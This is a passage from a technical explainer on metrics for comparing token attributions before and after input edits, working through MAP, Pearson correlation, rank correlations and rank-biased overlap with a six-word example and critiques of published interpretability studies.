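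The lowest English MAP that Wang and colleagues report is 18.0, or 0.18 as a fraction, for RoBERTa-large with integrated gradients on reading comprehension. Given these limits, every pair of lists would have scored more than 0.30 if both lists had been complete and contained the same tokens, so the average could not have been 0.18.

Unmatched tokens could lower the score, but it would take many of them. About a fifth of all tokens would need to lack a counterpart even if the matched tokens were in the worst possible order, and nearly two thirds if they were in random order. In the reading comprehension example that Wang and colleagues print, the question changes from "What part of France were the Normans located?" to "Where in France were the Normans located?", and the article excerpt stays the same. Almost every token in a pair like that has a counterpart.

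More likely, Wang and colleagues cut the lists. They describe Xᵒ and Xᵖ as the "sorted rationale token list" of each input. Their rationales contain only the top tokens, up to the average length of the human-marked rationales (20.1% of the input for English sentiment analysis, 50.4% for textual similarity and 10.4% for reading comprehension). With lists cut at 10.4%, the chance level is a little over 0.05. If so, the score of 18.0 would be about three times what unrelated attributions would get, which is still poor agreement.

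Their sentiment result for the same model and saliency method, 40.6 (0.406), supports this. If the lists were complete, that score would be worse than chance, and the edits would have had to push the rankings towards reversal. For lists cut at 20.1%, the chance level is 0.10 or slightly more, so the score is ordinary, though rather low.

A misprint is also possible. The same row of results also gives 18.0 for token F1, the measure of overlap with human rationales, and two different measures rarely have the same value to one decimal place. RoBERTa-base scored a MAP of 66.9 in the same test, and RoBERTa-large scored 61.9 on the Chinese version. But almost none of RoBERTa-large's English rationales overlapped the human ones by half or more, so integrated gradients may have worked badly on this model.

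Shen and colleagues probably cut their token lists too, although their wording suggests complete lists. They call Xᵒ and Xᵖ the sorted token lists of the two inputs, without the word "rationale". But they plot MAP against the length of the extracted rationale, and the length of a complete list is fixed. BERT-large with integrated gradients also scored between 0.38 and 0.42 on four of their five English test sets, where unrelated complete lists would score about 0.5.

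Wang and colleagues wrote that they would release their source code with the datasets, but there seems to be no public code for this measure that could settle the question. The answer matters a good deal for reproducing the numbers. At the sentiment ratio, which leaves one word of a six-word input, the running example would have a MAP of 0 instead of 0.79.

### Why longer rationales score higher

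Shen and colleagues tested how rationale length affects MAP, using RoBERTa-base with attention weights. MAP rose with length on all five kinds of test, but more slowly on grammar and word meaning than on factual knowledge, reasoning and computation. Overlap with human rationales also rose on the last three, and they concluded that the most important words perform poorly on interpretability for those tests.

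Some of that rise is arithmetic. The running example under alignment (a) shows how it works:

| Words kept | MAP | Chance level | Rescaled MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.17 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The rescaled score rises steeply from one word to three, so the disagreement is at the top of the ranking. MAP gains another 0.12 from three words to six, but the rescaled score is the same at six words as at three, so this gain comes only from a higher chance level.

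To estimate the size of the effect on longer inputs, suppose an attribution is equally stable at every depth. Let c be its stability on the rescaled scale, so that the share at depth i is c + (1 − c)·i/n. Averaging over the first k depths gives

MAP = c + (1 − c)·(k+1)/(2n)

For an input of 100 tokens, the formula gives these scores:

| Stability c | Top 10 tokens | Top 50 tokens | All 100 tokens |
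|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

For an attribution with a stability of 0.6, mean average precision is 0.18 higher over the full list than over the top 10 tokens, even though the attribution is equally stable at every depth. The increase is smaller for a more stable attribution because its score over the top 10 is already closer to the maximum.

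This fits the slower rise on grammar and word meaning quite well. The next table rescales the main Chinese results of Shen and colleagues for RoBERTa-base with attention weights, on the assumption that the lists were cut at the average length of the human rationales. The chance levels are approximate, since they are calculated as if the inputs were long and all the words were matched.

| Test set | Rationale length (% of input) | MAP | Approximate chance level | Rescaled MAP |
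|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 20.7 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Word meaning | 27.1 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Factual knowledge | 51.5 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Reasoning | 43.4 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Computation | 54.5 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

Grammar and word meaning have the highest rescaled scores, so their curves should be the flattest. Computation scores higher than word meaning before rescaling but lower afterwards.

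Shen and colleagues also state that MAP correlates positively with rationale length across the test sets. This is hard to see in their table, where the shortest rationales have the highest MAP and one of the longest has the lowest. The effect of length is clear only when the cut-off varies within a single test set.

The conclusion about the most important words may still be right. An evaluator could check it by rescaling the score at every length and seeing whether it still rises, as it does at the top of the six-word example. A rise in the raw MAP isn't enough, because any attribution that is less than perfectly stable would tend to produce one.

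The same adjustment matters when comparing tasks. RoBERTa-large with integrated gradients scored 40.6 on English sentiment analysis and 49.7 on textual similarity, but the rationales for textual similarity were two and a half times as long relative to the input. After rescaling, both scores are roughly 0.3.

### Lists of different lengths

If an edit adds or removes words, the two lists have different lengths. The formula averages over the length of the perturbed list, so the result depends on which input is treated as the original.

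Suppose someone adds "honestly" to "the film is a dull mess" and the other six words keep their order. The table compares adding the word with deleting it again, which swaps the two inputs.

| Rank of "honestly" | MAP when the edit adds it | MAP when the edit deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| First | 0.63 | 0.59 |

When the edit adds the word, the average covers seven depths, but the original has only six words, so the share at the seventh depth is at most 6/7, however stable the attribution is. When the edit deletes the word, the average stops after six depths and never reaches the last word of the longer list. A test set with more insertions than deletions will therefore score slightly differently from the same set with the original and edited inputs swapped.

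Cutting the lists at a percentage of the input length doesn't remove the problem. At 20.1%, a 20-word input keeps four words and a 25-word input keeps five. If the perturbed input is the longer one, its fifth word has no matching position in the other list, so even a perfectly stable attribution scores at most 0.96. A simpler method is to use the same k for both inputs, for example one based on the length of the shorter input. The score is then the same in both directions and can again reach 1 if all the top words have counterparts.

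Syntax changes can give the two versions different lengths and leave some words without a counterpart, and they have a large effect on MAP in Shen and colleagues' results. On the English factual knowledge set, RoBERTa-base with attention weights has a MAP of 0.63 over all pairs and 0.85 without the syntax changes. Some of the gap may come from the model, but some must come from words such as "were" and "by" that appear in only one version, particularly if they rank high. To separate the two, the evaluator can remove words without a counterpart from both lists before ranking. MAP then measures only whether the shared words kept their order. The evaluator should also report how many words were removed, because an inserted word that ranks at the top is a sign of instability.

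Repeated words can instead raise the score. G checks only whether a token is in a list, so if the program identifies tokens by their spelling, one word can match twice. Suppose the top two tokens of the perturbed input are separate occurrences of "dull", and the original's top two are "dull" and "ending". Both occurrences count as matches, so the share at depth 2 is 1 when it should be 0.5. In a long passage full of "the" and "of", the increase can be considerable unless the evaluator has numbered the occurrences.

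## Computing Pearson correlation

MAP would be the same in the running example if "mess" had beaten "dull" by 0.01 instead of 0.13, because it uses only the order of the words. The Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves:

r = Σ (o_i − ō)(p_i − p̄) / √( Σ (o_i − ō)² · Σ (p_i − p̄)² )

- o_i and p_i are the original and perturbed scores of the i-th matched pair of words.
- ō and p̄ are the averages of the two lists.
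- Each sum runs over all the pairs.

A pair adds to the numerator when its two scores lie on the same side of their averages, and subtracts from it when they lie on opposite sides. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Under alignment (a), which matches "film" with "movie", there are six pairs. Both lists add up to 1, so both averages are 0.167.

| Pair | Original minus average | Perturbed minus average | Product |
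|---|---|---|---|
| the – the | −0.147 | −0.127 | 0.0186 |
| film – movie | −0.067 | 0.033 | −0.0022 |
| is – is | −0.117 | −0.137 | 0.0159 |
| a – a | −0.157 | −0.147 | 0.0230 |
| dull – dull | 0.333 | 0.123 | 0.0411 |
| mess – mess | 0.153 | 0.253 | 0.0388 |
| Sum | | | 0.1352 |

The squared differences add up to 0.1987 for the original and 0.1367 for the perturbed input, so r = 0.1352 / √(0.1987 × 0.1367) = 0.82.

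Alignment (b), which includes two virtual tokens with scores of zero, has seven pairs and an average score of 0.143. The numerator is 0.1390, the squared differences sum to 0.2225 and 0.1605, and r is 0.74.

Unlike MAP, Pearson correlation has a chance level of 0. If one of the lists is shuffled at random, r averages 0 over all possible orders, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of words. This is 0.45 for six words and 0.23 for 20, so a single pair of short lists is weak evidence here too.

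### What the coefficient ignores

Adding the same amount to every score in a list doesn't change r, and neither does multiplying them all by the same positive number. This is convenient for gradient methods, whose raw scores have no fixed scale.

It also hides some real changes. Suppose the perturbed scores were 0.200 for "dull", 0.182 for "mess", 0.160 for "movie", 0.155 for "is", 0.152 for "the" and 0.151 for "a". Each is a tenth of the original score plus 0.15, so r is exactly 1. MAP is also 1 because the order hasn't changed. But two words clearly stand out in the original attribution, whereas even "dull" and "a" have similar scores in this one.

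When scores are signed, adding the same amount to every score can reverse a word's role without affecting r. If three words score 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 before the edit and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 after it, r is 1, although the last word has gone from opposing the prediction to supporting it. An evaluator who cares about such changes should also report the mean and spread of each list.

Sakib and colleagues use cosine similarity, which has the same formula as Pearson correlation but doesn't subtract the averages. Rescaling the scores doesn't change it, but adding the same constant to all of them can. For the running example, cosine similarity is 0.91, compared with 0.82 for Pearson correlation. It is higher mainly because vectors of scores that are never negative always point in broadly the same direction.

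### How large scores dominate

If two lists are identical and two words in one of them exchange scores, the correlation falls by the square of the difference between those scores, divided by the sum of the scores' squared differences from their average. Exchanging the original scores of "dull" and "mess", which are 0.18 apart, lowers r by 0.16. Exchanging those of "is" and "the", which are 0.03 apart, lowers it by less than 0.005. The exchange at the top of the list lowers r 36 times as much as the other but lowers MAP only four times as much, which for most purposes is an advantage of Pearson.

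The disadvantage appears when one word has nearly all the weight:

| Word | Original score | Perturbed score |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| mess | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| film / movie | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| is | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| the | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| a | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Pearson's r is 0.99 even though the ranking of the five words other than "dull" is reversed. Without "dull", r is −0.93. MAP is 0.69, not far above its chance level of 0.58.

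When the top word keeps its score and the others only exchange theirs, the correlation is

r = (D + ρS) / (D + S)

Here ρ is the correlation among the other words, S is the sum of the squared differences between their scores and their average score, and D is (n − 1)/n times the squared difference between the top score and that average. In this case S is 0.003 and D is 0.481, so the other words have almost no effect on r, whatever their order.

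Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, consider this an advantage of Pearson correlation because they care more about relative importance than exact order. That is reasonable if the reader needs only the word "dull", but less so if the second and third words matter too, or if the dominant token has a high score for some uninteresting reason.

Suppose an end marker takes half of the attention in both versions of the running example, and the six words share the other half in the same proportions as before. If the evaluator forgets to remove the marker, r rises from 0.82 to 0.96.

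*Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) describes a similar effect when comparing the outputs of two models. If two independent models are both almost always right, their outputs cluster tightly at the extremes, which pushes the Pearson correlation towards 1 even though neither model depends on the other. A token that always gets a high score can also raise the correlation between two lists of attributions. A simple check is to remove the top word from both lists and compute r again.

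A dominant score can also make r look too low. Suppose the edit keeps the ranking but concentrates the weight, so that "dull" rises to 0.95 and the others score 0.020, 0.012, 0.009, 0.006 and 0.003. MAP is 1, but r is 0.83, almost the same as in the running example, where the top two words changed places. *Ties Matter* (2023), which discusses measures for judging machine translation, likewise notes that Pearson rates a noisy but roughly linear relationship much higher than a perfectly ordered nonlinear one. It recommends reporting Pearson with a rank correlation when both the values and the order matter.

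### Long tails and padding with zeros

In a long input, most words usually have scores close to 0. Each such word lies below the average in both lists, so it counts as agreement. The next table shows what happens when the running example gains extra words that score 0 both times:

| Total number of words | r |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.90 |

Nothing about "dull", "mess" or "movie" has changed. As the tail grows, both averages approach 0, and r approaches the cosine similarity of 0.91. So the same disagreement about the important words produces a slightly higher correlation in a long text than in a short one.

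A long tail also limits how low r can go. With 150 words, no negative scores and the same concentration as in the example, the lowest possible value is about −0.02. Two attributions that disagree completely about the important words will therefore score near 0. A reader who expects −1 for complete disagreement may overestimate how well they agree.

Virtual tokens add zeros to only one of the two lists, which can have a much bigger effect on r. Suppose a saliency method is perfectly stable, so every word keeps its original score, but the program fails to match one word with the annotator's replacement for it. The drop in r is proportional to the square of that word's score. For comparison, the table also gives MAP over the complete lists.

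| Replaced word | Its score | r | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| film | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| mess | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| dull | 0.50 | −0.12 | 0.59 |

An unmatched word hardly affects Pearson correlation if it is minor, but if it is the most important word, a perfectly stable attribution looks worse than random. The evaluator should therefore check the alignment before looking at any correlation when a test set has many synonyms for important words.

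Some padding is unavoidable when an edit inserts or deletes a word. If someone adds "honestly" to the perturbed sentence and it scores 0, its virtual partner also scores 0, and r rises from 0.82 to 0.84. If "honestly" scores highly, r falls, as it should. The evaluator can report r with and without the padded pairs to show how much of the disagreement comes from words that appear in only one version.

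### The range is −1 to 1

The coefficient can be negative, although Shen and colleagues, who use the standard formula, state that it ranges from 0 to 1. Negative values also occur with real text. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, searched for word substitutions that change an attribution as much as possible without changing the predicted class. In one news item they replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", "location" with "places" and "romania" with "rumania". The classifier still labelled it as world news, with a confidence of 0.97 instead of 0.99, but the correlation between the integrated gradients scores before and after the substitutions was −0.07.

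During their search, Ivankay and colleagues rescale the coefficient to run from 0 to 1 by computing (r + 1)/2. On that scale, unrelated attributions score about 0.5, and the running example scores 0.91 instead of 0.82. They report the ordinary coefficient in their results, which is safer. Setting negative values to 0 instead raises the average and hides the worst failures.

### Averaging only the significant pairs

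Shen and colleagues mention in a footnote that their reported values cover only pairs with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from 0 if the two lists were unrelated. The usual test, as a workbook from the University of Sheffield explains, converts r into

t = r · √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and compares it with a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The shorter the input, the higher r must be to pass. For six words the cut-off is 0.811, according to Palomar College's *Critical values for Pearson’s Correlation table (r table)*, which lists it under 4 degrees of freedom.

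In the running example, alignment (a) just passes, with r = 0.820 and a p-value of 0.046. Alignment (b) has seven pairs and a cut-off of 0.754, so its r of 0.736 fails, with a p-value of 0.06. The decision to match "film" with "movie" therefore determines whether this example enters the average.

The filter removes the cases of poor agreement that the test exists to find. Suppose ten pairs of inputs have correlations of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0 and −0.20. Their true average is 0.52. After the filter, the average depends on how long the inputs are:

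| Words per input | Cut-off | Pairs kept | Average of the kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.811 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.754 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.632 | 5 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.444 | 6 | 0.80 |

The shortest inputs get the best average because the filter is strictest for them.

Even random attributions can have a high average correlation after filtering. Of the 720 ways to assign the example's six perturbed scores to the words, 36 pass the filter. All 36 correlations are positive, because scores this uneven can't produce an r below −0.75, and their average is 0.88. A saliency method that shuffled these scores at random would therefore appear highly consistent to anyone who didn't know how many pairs had been left out. Shen and colleagues don't report that number. Most of their inputs are longer than six words, so the distortion is probably milder, but the results alone aren't enough to tell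 by how much.

Their lowest English result, an average of 0.39 for BERT-large with integrated gradients on the reasoning set, suggests that the filter also let negative correlations through. For inputs of 24 words or fewer, a positive correlation must exceed 0.40 to pass. The reasoning inputs are sentences like the one about broken glass, which has 12 words and a cut-off of 0.576. Unless many of the inputs were much longer, the average could be as low as 0.39 only if some correlations were strongly negative, which would contradict the stated range of 0 to 1.

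Ding and Koehn mention no such filter. One of their templates produces "The bride examined the son for injuries because", which has eight words and would need a correlation of at least 0.707 to pass the filter. Some of their averages on this dataset are below 0.20. Their Pearson values are therefore not comparable with those of Shen and colleagues, even though both papers use the same formula.

### Why the p-value is doubtful anyway

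The test assumes that the data are normally distributed, and the University of Sheffield workbook warns against using it when they aren't. Token scores usually aren't normally distributed, since a few are large and most are close to 0.

A permutation test avoids this assumption by counting how many of the possible orders give a correlation at least as high as the observed one. In the running example, 33 of the 720 orders do, which is 4.6%. This is almost the same as the p-value from the formula, so the lack of normality has little effect on the p-value here.

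A more serious problem is that both tests assume every order is equally likely if the attributions are unrelated. Words in a sentence don't behave like independent draws, because almost any saliency method will probably score "dull", "mess" and "film" higher than "the", "is" and "a", whatever the model is doing.

Suppose the perturbed scores keep this division but are otherwise random, so the three highest scores go to the content words in any order and the three lowest go to the other words in any order. The 36 possible arrangements have an average correlation of 0.70, and 15 of them (42%) have a correlation of at least 0.82. The example's correlation of 0.82 is therefore unremarkable for two attributions that agree only on which words carry content, although its p-value is below 0.05.

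An evaluator doesn't need a p-value for each pair, because the goal is to measure how stable the attributions are across the test set. Low correlations count toward that measurement as much as high ones.

### Undefined values and averages

If all the scores in a list are equal, the denominator is 0 and the coefficient is undefined. This can happen when a gradient method returns 0 for every token, or when attention is spread perfectly evenly. The scientific computing library SciPy then issues a warning and returns "nan" ("not a number"). It also warns when a list is nearly constant, because rounding errors can then determine the result.

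A single undefined correlation makes an ordinary average undefined too, so many programs skip such values. But if an edit makes a clear attribution completely flat, skipping the pair removes an obvious failure from the average. The evaluator should count these pairs and report them separately. Very short inputs also need care because, with two words, r is always 1 or −1 when it is defined, however small the differences between the scores.

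The best way to summarize r over a test set is to compute it for each pair and take the unweighted average, as Ding and Koehn do. Computing a single correlation over the words from all pairs gives a different and usually misleading result. If the scores of each input add up to 1, the average score per word is 0.20 in a five-word input and 0.02 in a 50-word input. The combined correlation can then be high just because both versions of a short text have higher scores than both versions of a long one.

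Statisticians often average correlations with the Fisher transformation, which converts each r to artanh(r), averages the results and converts back. For correlations of 0.99 and 0.20, this gives 0.89, while the plain average is 0.60. The transformation is useful when several samples estimate the same underlying correlation. Here the pairs are different cases, and one near-perfect pair should not make up for a bad one. The transformation also fails when r is 1, since artanh(1) is infinite.

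When one original has several edited versions, the evaluator should average their correlations first, so that an original with ten versions doesn't count ten times as much as an original with one. The median and the share of pairs below a fixed level, such as 0.5, are also worth reporting, because an average of 0.75 could come from attributions that are all moderately stable or from a mixture of very stable and very unstable ones.

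### Comparing Pearson with MAP

Shen and colleagues report a second MAP value, MAP*, which excludes syntax changes, as their Pearson correlation does. Syntax changes tend to have the lowest MAP, so comparing Pearson with the ordinary MAP would make Pearson look more favourable just because it excludes the hardest pairs.

MAP* probably also covers only the pairs whose Pearson correlation was significant. For RoBERTa-base with attention weights on the Chinese factual knowledge set, MAP is 0.769 for dispensable words and 0.775 for important words, but MAP* is 0.90. An average over all the pairs of both kinds would have to lie between 0.769 and 0.775.

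The same is true in English, where MAP is 0.783 and 0.750 for these two kinds of edit and MAP* is 0.85. Leaving out syntax changes therefore explains only part of the rise from the overall MAP of 0.63. The rest probably comes from dropping pairs with weak correlations.

MAP* still makes the comparison between the two measures fairer. Shen and colleagues observe that the gap between saliency methods is smaller in Pearson than in MAP. For BERT-base on Chinese grammar, for example, attention scores higher than integrated gradients by 0.05 in Pearson, 0.15 in MAP and 0.16 in MAP*, so the difference in pairs doesn't explain the smaller gap in Pearson. But the filter pushes both methods' Pearson values towards the top of the scale, which would narrow the gap even if the methods differed considerably in stability. A proper comparison of the measures would require computing both on every pair that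 can be aligned, without a filter.

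## Choosing among rank correlations and overlap measures

The running example has a MAP of 0.79 and a Pearson correlation of 0.82, so its two attributions look fairly similar. Other common measures produce scores as low as 0 and as high as 1 for the same two lists. The scores below use alignment (a), which matches "film" with "movie", except where the text mentions (b).

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

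Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation of the rank positions. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words. In the example, "dull", "mess", "is" and "the" each moved by one place and the other two words stayed where they were, so Σd² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) defines the robustness of an explanation as this coefficient, computed between the attributions before and after a perturbation.

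Kendall's tau instead looks at the words two at a time and asks whether the same word ranks higher in both lists:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

C is the number of word pairs that keep their order and D is the number that reverse it. Six words form 15 pairs. The pairs "dull"/"mess" and "is"/"the" reverse their order and the other 13 keep it, so τ = (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73.

The two scores here show a similar level of agreement, even though rho is higher. Both coefficients run from −1 to 1 and average 0 for unrelated orders, but random orders of six words have a standard deviation of 0.45 in rho and 0.35 in tau, so both scores are about two standard deviations above chance.

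The two coefficients differ more when one word moves a long way, because rho squares the distance each word moves. If "a" moved from last place to first and the other words kept their order, rho would be 0.14 and tau 0.33.

*Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) identifies two limitations of Kendall's tau: it requires both rankings to contain exactly the same items, and it weights every rank equally. Spearman's rho has the same limitations. Under alignment (b), "film" and "movie" have no counterparts, so the evaluator must drop them. Rho then falls to 0.80 and tau to 0.60, even though the dropped word had kept its place.

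Weighting the word pairs makes reversals near the top of the list count more than those near the bottom. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for the reward models used to train language models, weights each pair by 1/(r_i + r_j + 2), where r_i and r_j are the two items' ranks in the first list, counted from 0. In the example, the reversal of "dull" and "mess" has a weight of 1/3 and that of "is" and "the" has a weight of 1/9. The weighted tau is 0.63.

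### Top-k overlap and rank-biased overlap

Top-k overlap is the share that MAP computes at each depth, computed at a single depth k. In the example, it is 0 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 2. It depends only on which tokens are in the top k, not on their order. The evaluator should fix k before computing anything, for example at the number of words that users will see highlighted, because otherwise it is easy to choose a k that makes the results look better.

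Rank-biased overlap (RBO) avoids a single cut-off. Like MAP, it averages the overlap over all depths, but each depth counts for less than the one before. For lists that never end, *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) gives the formula as

RBO = (1 − p) · Σ_i p^(i−1) · A_i

where A_i is the top-i overlap and p is a number between 0 and 1. One way to understand p is to imagine a reader who looks at the top word and then, after each word, continues to the next with probability p. On average this reader sees 1/(1 − p) words, which is 2 words at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 0.9. Corsi (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, notes that researchers often use the measure to compare search engines.

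A sentence does end, so the formula needs an assumption about the missing depths. Extrapolated RBO assumes that the overlap at the last depth n would continue forever:

RBO = pⁿ · A_n + (1 − p) · Σ_i p^(i−1) · A_i, with i running from 1 to n

The overlaps at depths 1 to 6 in the example are 0, 1, 1, 0.75, 1 and 1. The rank-biased overlap is therefore 0.88 at p = 0.9 and 0.48 at p = 0.5.

Some papers, including *Personalized RewardBench* and *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025), print the sum without the extra term. The highest possible score is then 1 − pⁿ. With six words and p = 0.9, identical lists would score only 0.47, and the example would score 0.35. An evaluator should therefore check that a program returns 1 for two identical short lists.

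RBO also has a chance level, which is easy to overlook. For complete lists of the same n words, unrelated orders have an average extrapolated RBO of

(1 − pⁿ) / (n(1 − p))

With six words, the chance level is 0.78 at p = 0.9 and 0.33 at p = 0.5. Rescaling the scores as for MAP turns the 0.88 at p = 0.9 into 0.46 and the 0.48 at p = 0.5 into 0.23. The 0.88 looked excellent mainly because six-word lists can hardly score low at p = 0.9. The chance level at p = 0.9 falls to 0.44 for 20 words and 0.07 for 150.

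### Why the same two lists look stable or unstable

The measures differ in how much they deduct for each of the two swaps in the example's ranking.

| Measure | Deduction for "dull" and "mess" | Deduction for "is" and "the" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 overlap | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Weighted tau | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
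| MAP | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Whether the attribution is stable therefore depends on whether the reader cares about the single top word, which changed, or only about which two words rank highest, which did not.

In long inputs, the differences can reverse which of two attributions looks more stable. Suppose an input has 150 words. In one case, the top word drops to last place and the others keep their order. In another, the top 15 words keep their order and the remaining 135 are shuffled randomly. The second row gives averages.

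| Change | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | MAP | RBO, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top word drops to last place | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Only the bottom 135 words change order | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

Most people who use attributions would worry far more about losing the top word, and only RBO gives that case the lower score. The rank correlations are low in the second case because about four fifths of all word pairs consist of two words from the bottom 135, whose scores are probably all close to 0.

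### The argument for Pearson over Kendall

Jukić and colleagues argue that rank correlations such as Kendall's tau turn tiny differences between scores into changes of rank, both among the many unimportant words and among top words with similar scores. They therefore recommend Pearson correlation instead.

Their toy example is the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". One saliency method gives "great" a score of 1.00 and the other words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06. A second method gives "great" 0.80 and the other words the same small scores in reverse order. Between the two sets of scores, Kendall's tau is −0.43 and Pearson's r is 0.99.

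They then compared the two measures on real models, DistilBERT (a small transformer) and a recurrent network with attention. The models classified text from four datasets: film reviews (IMDB), short sentiment examples (SST), subjective and objective film snippets (SUBJ), and questions (TREC). For each input, they computed how well four saliency methods (DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and a SHAP variant of each) agreed with one another. They averaged the results over five training runs.

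Pearson correlation was consistently higher than Kendall correlation, except where two methods gave such similar scores that both measures were 1. For DistilBERT, average agreement over all pairs of methods ranged across the four datasets from 0.15 to 0.18 by Kendall and from 0.28 to 0.36 by Pearson. Jukić and colleagues conclude that the higher scores estimate agreement better.

That doesn't follow. Adding 0.2 to every Kendall score would also make the scores higher. The two coefficients are on different scales, and Kendall is usually closer to 0 for the same data. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the expected relationship would be

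τ = (2/π) · arcsin(r)

This is only a rough guide for token scores, but it shows how much of the gap comes from the change of scale. The next table applies it to the agreement between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on the recurrent network.

| Dataset | Pearson | Kendall expected from Pearson | Kendall reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| SST | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| TREC | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
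| IMDB | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

On SUBJ and SST, the change of scale accounts for nearly the whole gap. On IMDB, Kendall is well below the expected value. IMDB's full film reviews contain many words that hardly matter, so small reorderings of unimportant words should lower Kendall most there. The data from Jukić and colleagues therefore give their argument some support, but much less than the raw gap suggests.

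Their toy example is also a case of one dominant word inflating Pearson. Without "great", both coefficients are −1.

The choice of measure can change the result of an experiment. Jukić and colleagues also tested conicity, a training penalty that discourages a model from representing all the words of an input in nearly the same way. They report that it improved agreement by both Kendall and Pearson correlation. But for the recurrent network on IMDB, it raised the average Kendall from 0.47 to 0.52 and lowered the average Pearson from 0.72 to 0.64. On SUBJ, it lowered Kendall from 0.52 to 0.48 and raised Pearson from 0.66 to 0.70. The study has no cases where the true agreement is known, so we can't tell from it which measure was right.

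It also compares different saliency methods on the same input, whereas a consistency test compares one saliency method on two inputs. Unimportant words cause the same problem in both. But ignoring scale, as Pearson does, makes more sense when two saliency methods use different numerical scales than when an edit flattens one method's scores.

### Studies in which the measure changed the verdict

Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, tested how the choice of measure affects comparisons of explanations before and after an input is edited. They used LIME to explain DistilBERT's predictions on tweets, averaging 11 words, and on descriptions of medical symptoms, averaging 29. An automatic search replaced words with others of similar meaning to try to push the similarity of the two explanations below a threshold without changing the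 predicted class. They repeated this with nine measures and four thresholds, using 50 examples each time.

These were the success rates when the similarity had to fall below 50%:

| Measure | Tweets | Symptom descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| "Kendall" | 100% | 100% |
| Jaccard index | 88% | 98% |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 92% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 40% | 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 29% | 20% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 7% | 8% |

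(The Jaccard index is the number of words the two lists share, divided by the number of different words in both together. Spearman's footrule adds up the distances that the words moved, without squaring them.)

LIME fails every time or almost never, depending on the measure. Burger and colleagues conclude that Kendall and Jaccard are of limited use here and that RBO offers a good balance, though the evaluator has to choose p. They caution that Kendall may be more useful for saliency methods with less randomness than LIME.

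The result for Kendall needs a larger caveat. Their formula counts the positions at which the two lists contain different words, which is not Kendall's tau. In the running example, only "film" and "a" keep their positions, so the similarity is 0.33 instead of 0.73. If the last of 11 words moved to the top, every other word would shift by one place and the similarity would be 0, while the real tau would be 0.64. If the code follows the printed formula, the success rate of 100% is no evidence against Kendall's tau. (Other papers use the name differently again. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Kendall's correlation as the share of feature pairs in the same order, which is 0.87 for the example and 0.5 for unrelated lists.)

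The thresholds also mean different things for different measures. For 11 matched words, the chance level of RBO at p = 0.9 is 0.62, which is above even the most lenient threshold of 60%, so an edit that put the words in random order would usually count as a failed attack. The problem is smaller for the symptom descriptions, because the chance level for 29 words is 0.33.

RBO is simpler to interpret at p = 0.5. The score can't fall below about 0.69 if the top word stays the same, and it can't exceed 0.5 if the top word changes. Success at either the 50% or the 60% threshold therefore means that the search changed the top word, which is why the success rates at the two thresholds are identical, at 40% for tweets and 24% for symptom descriptions. Because these rates come from a search for damaging edits, ordinary edits would probably change the top word less often.

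A word can also count as changed only because the search replaced it. In one example, "vomit" became "puked" and stayed in third place, but comparing the words by spelling counts this as a change. Burger and colleagues' 2025 follow-up proposes partial credit for words with similar meanings, and argues that earlier conclusions about instability may be inaccurate without it. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by first aligning each replaced word with its replacement.

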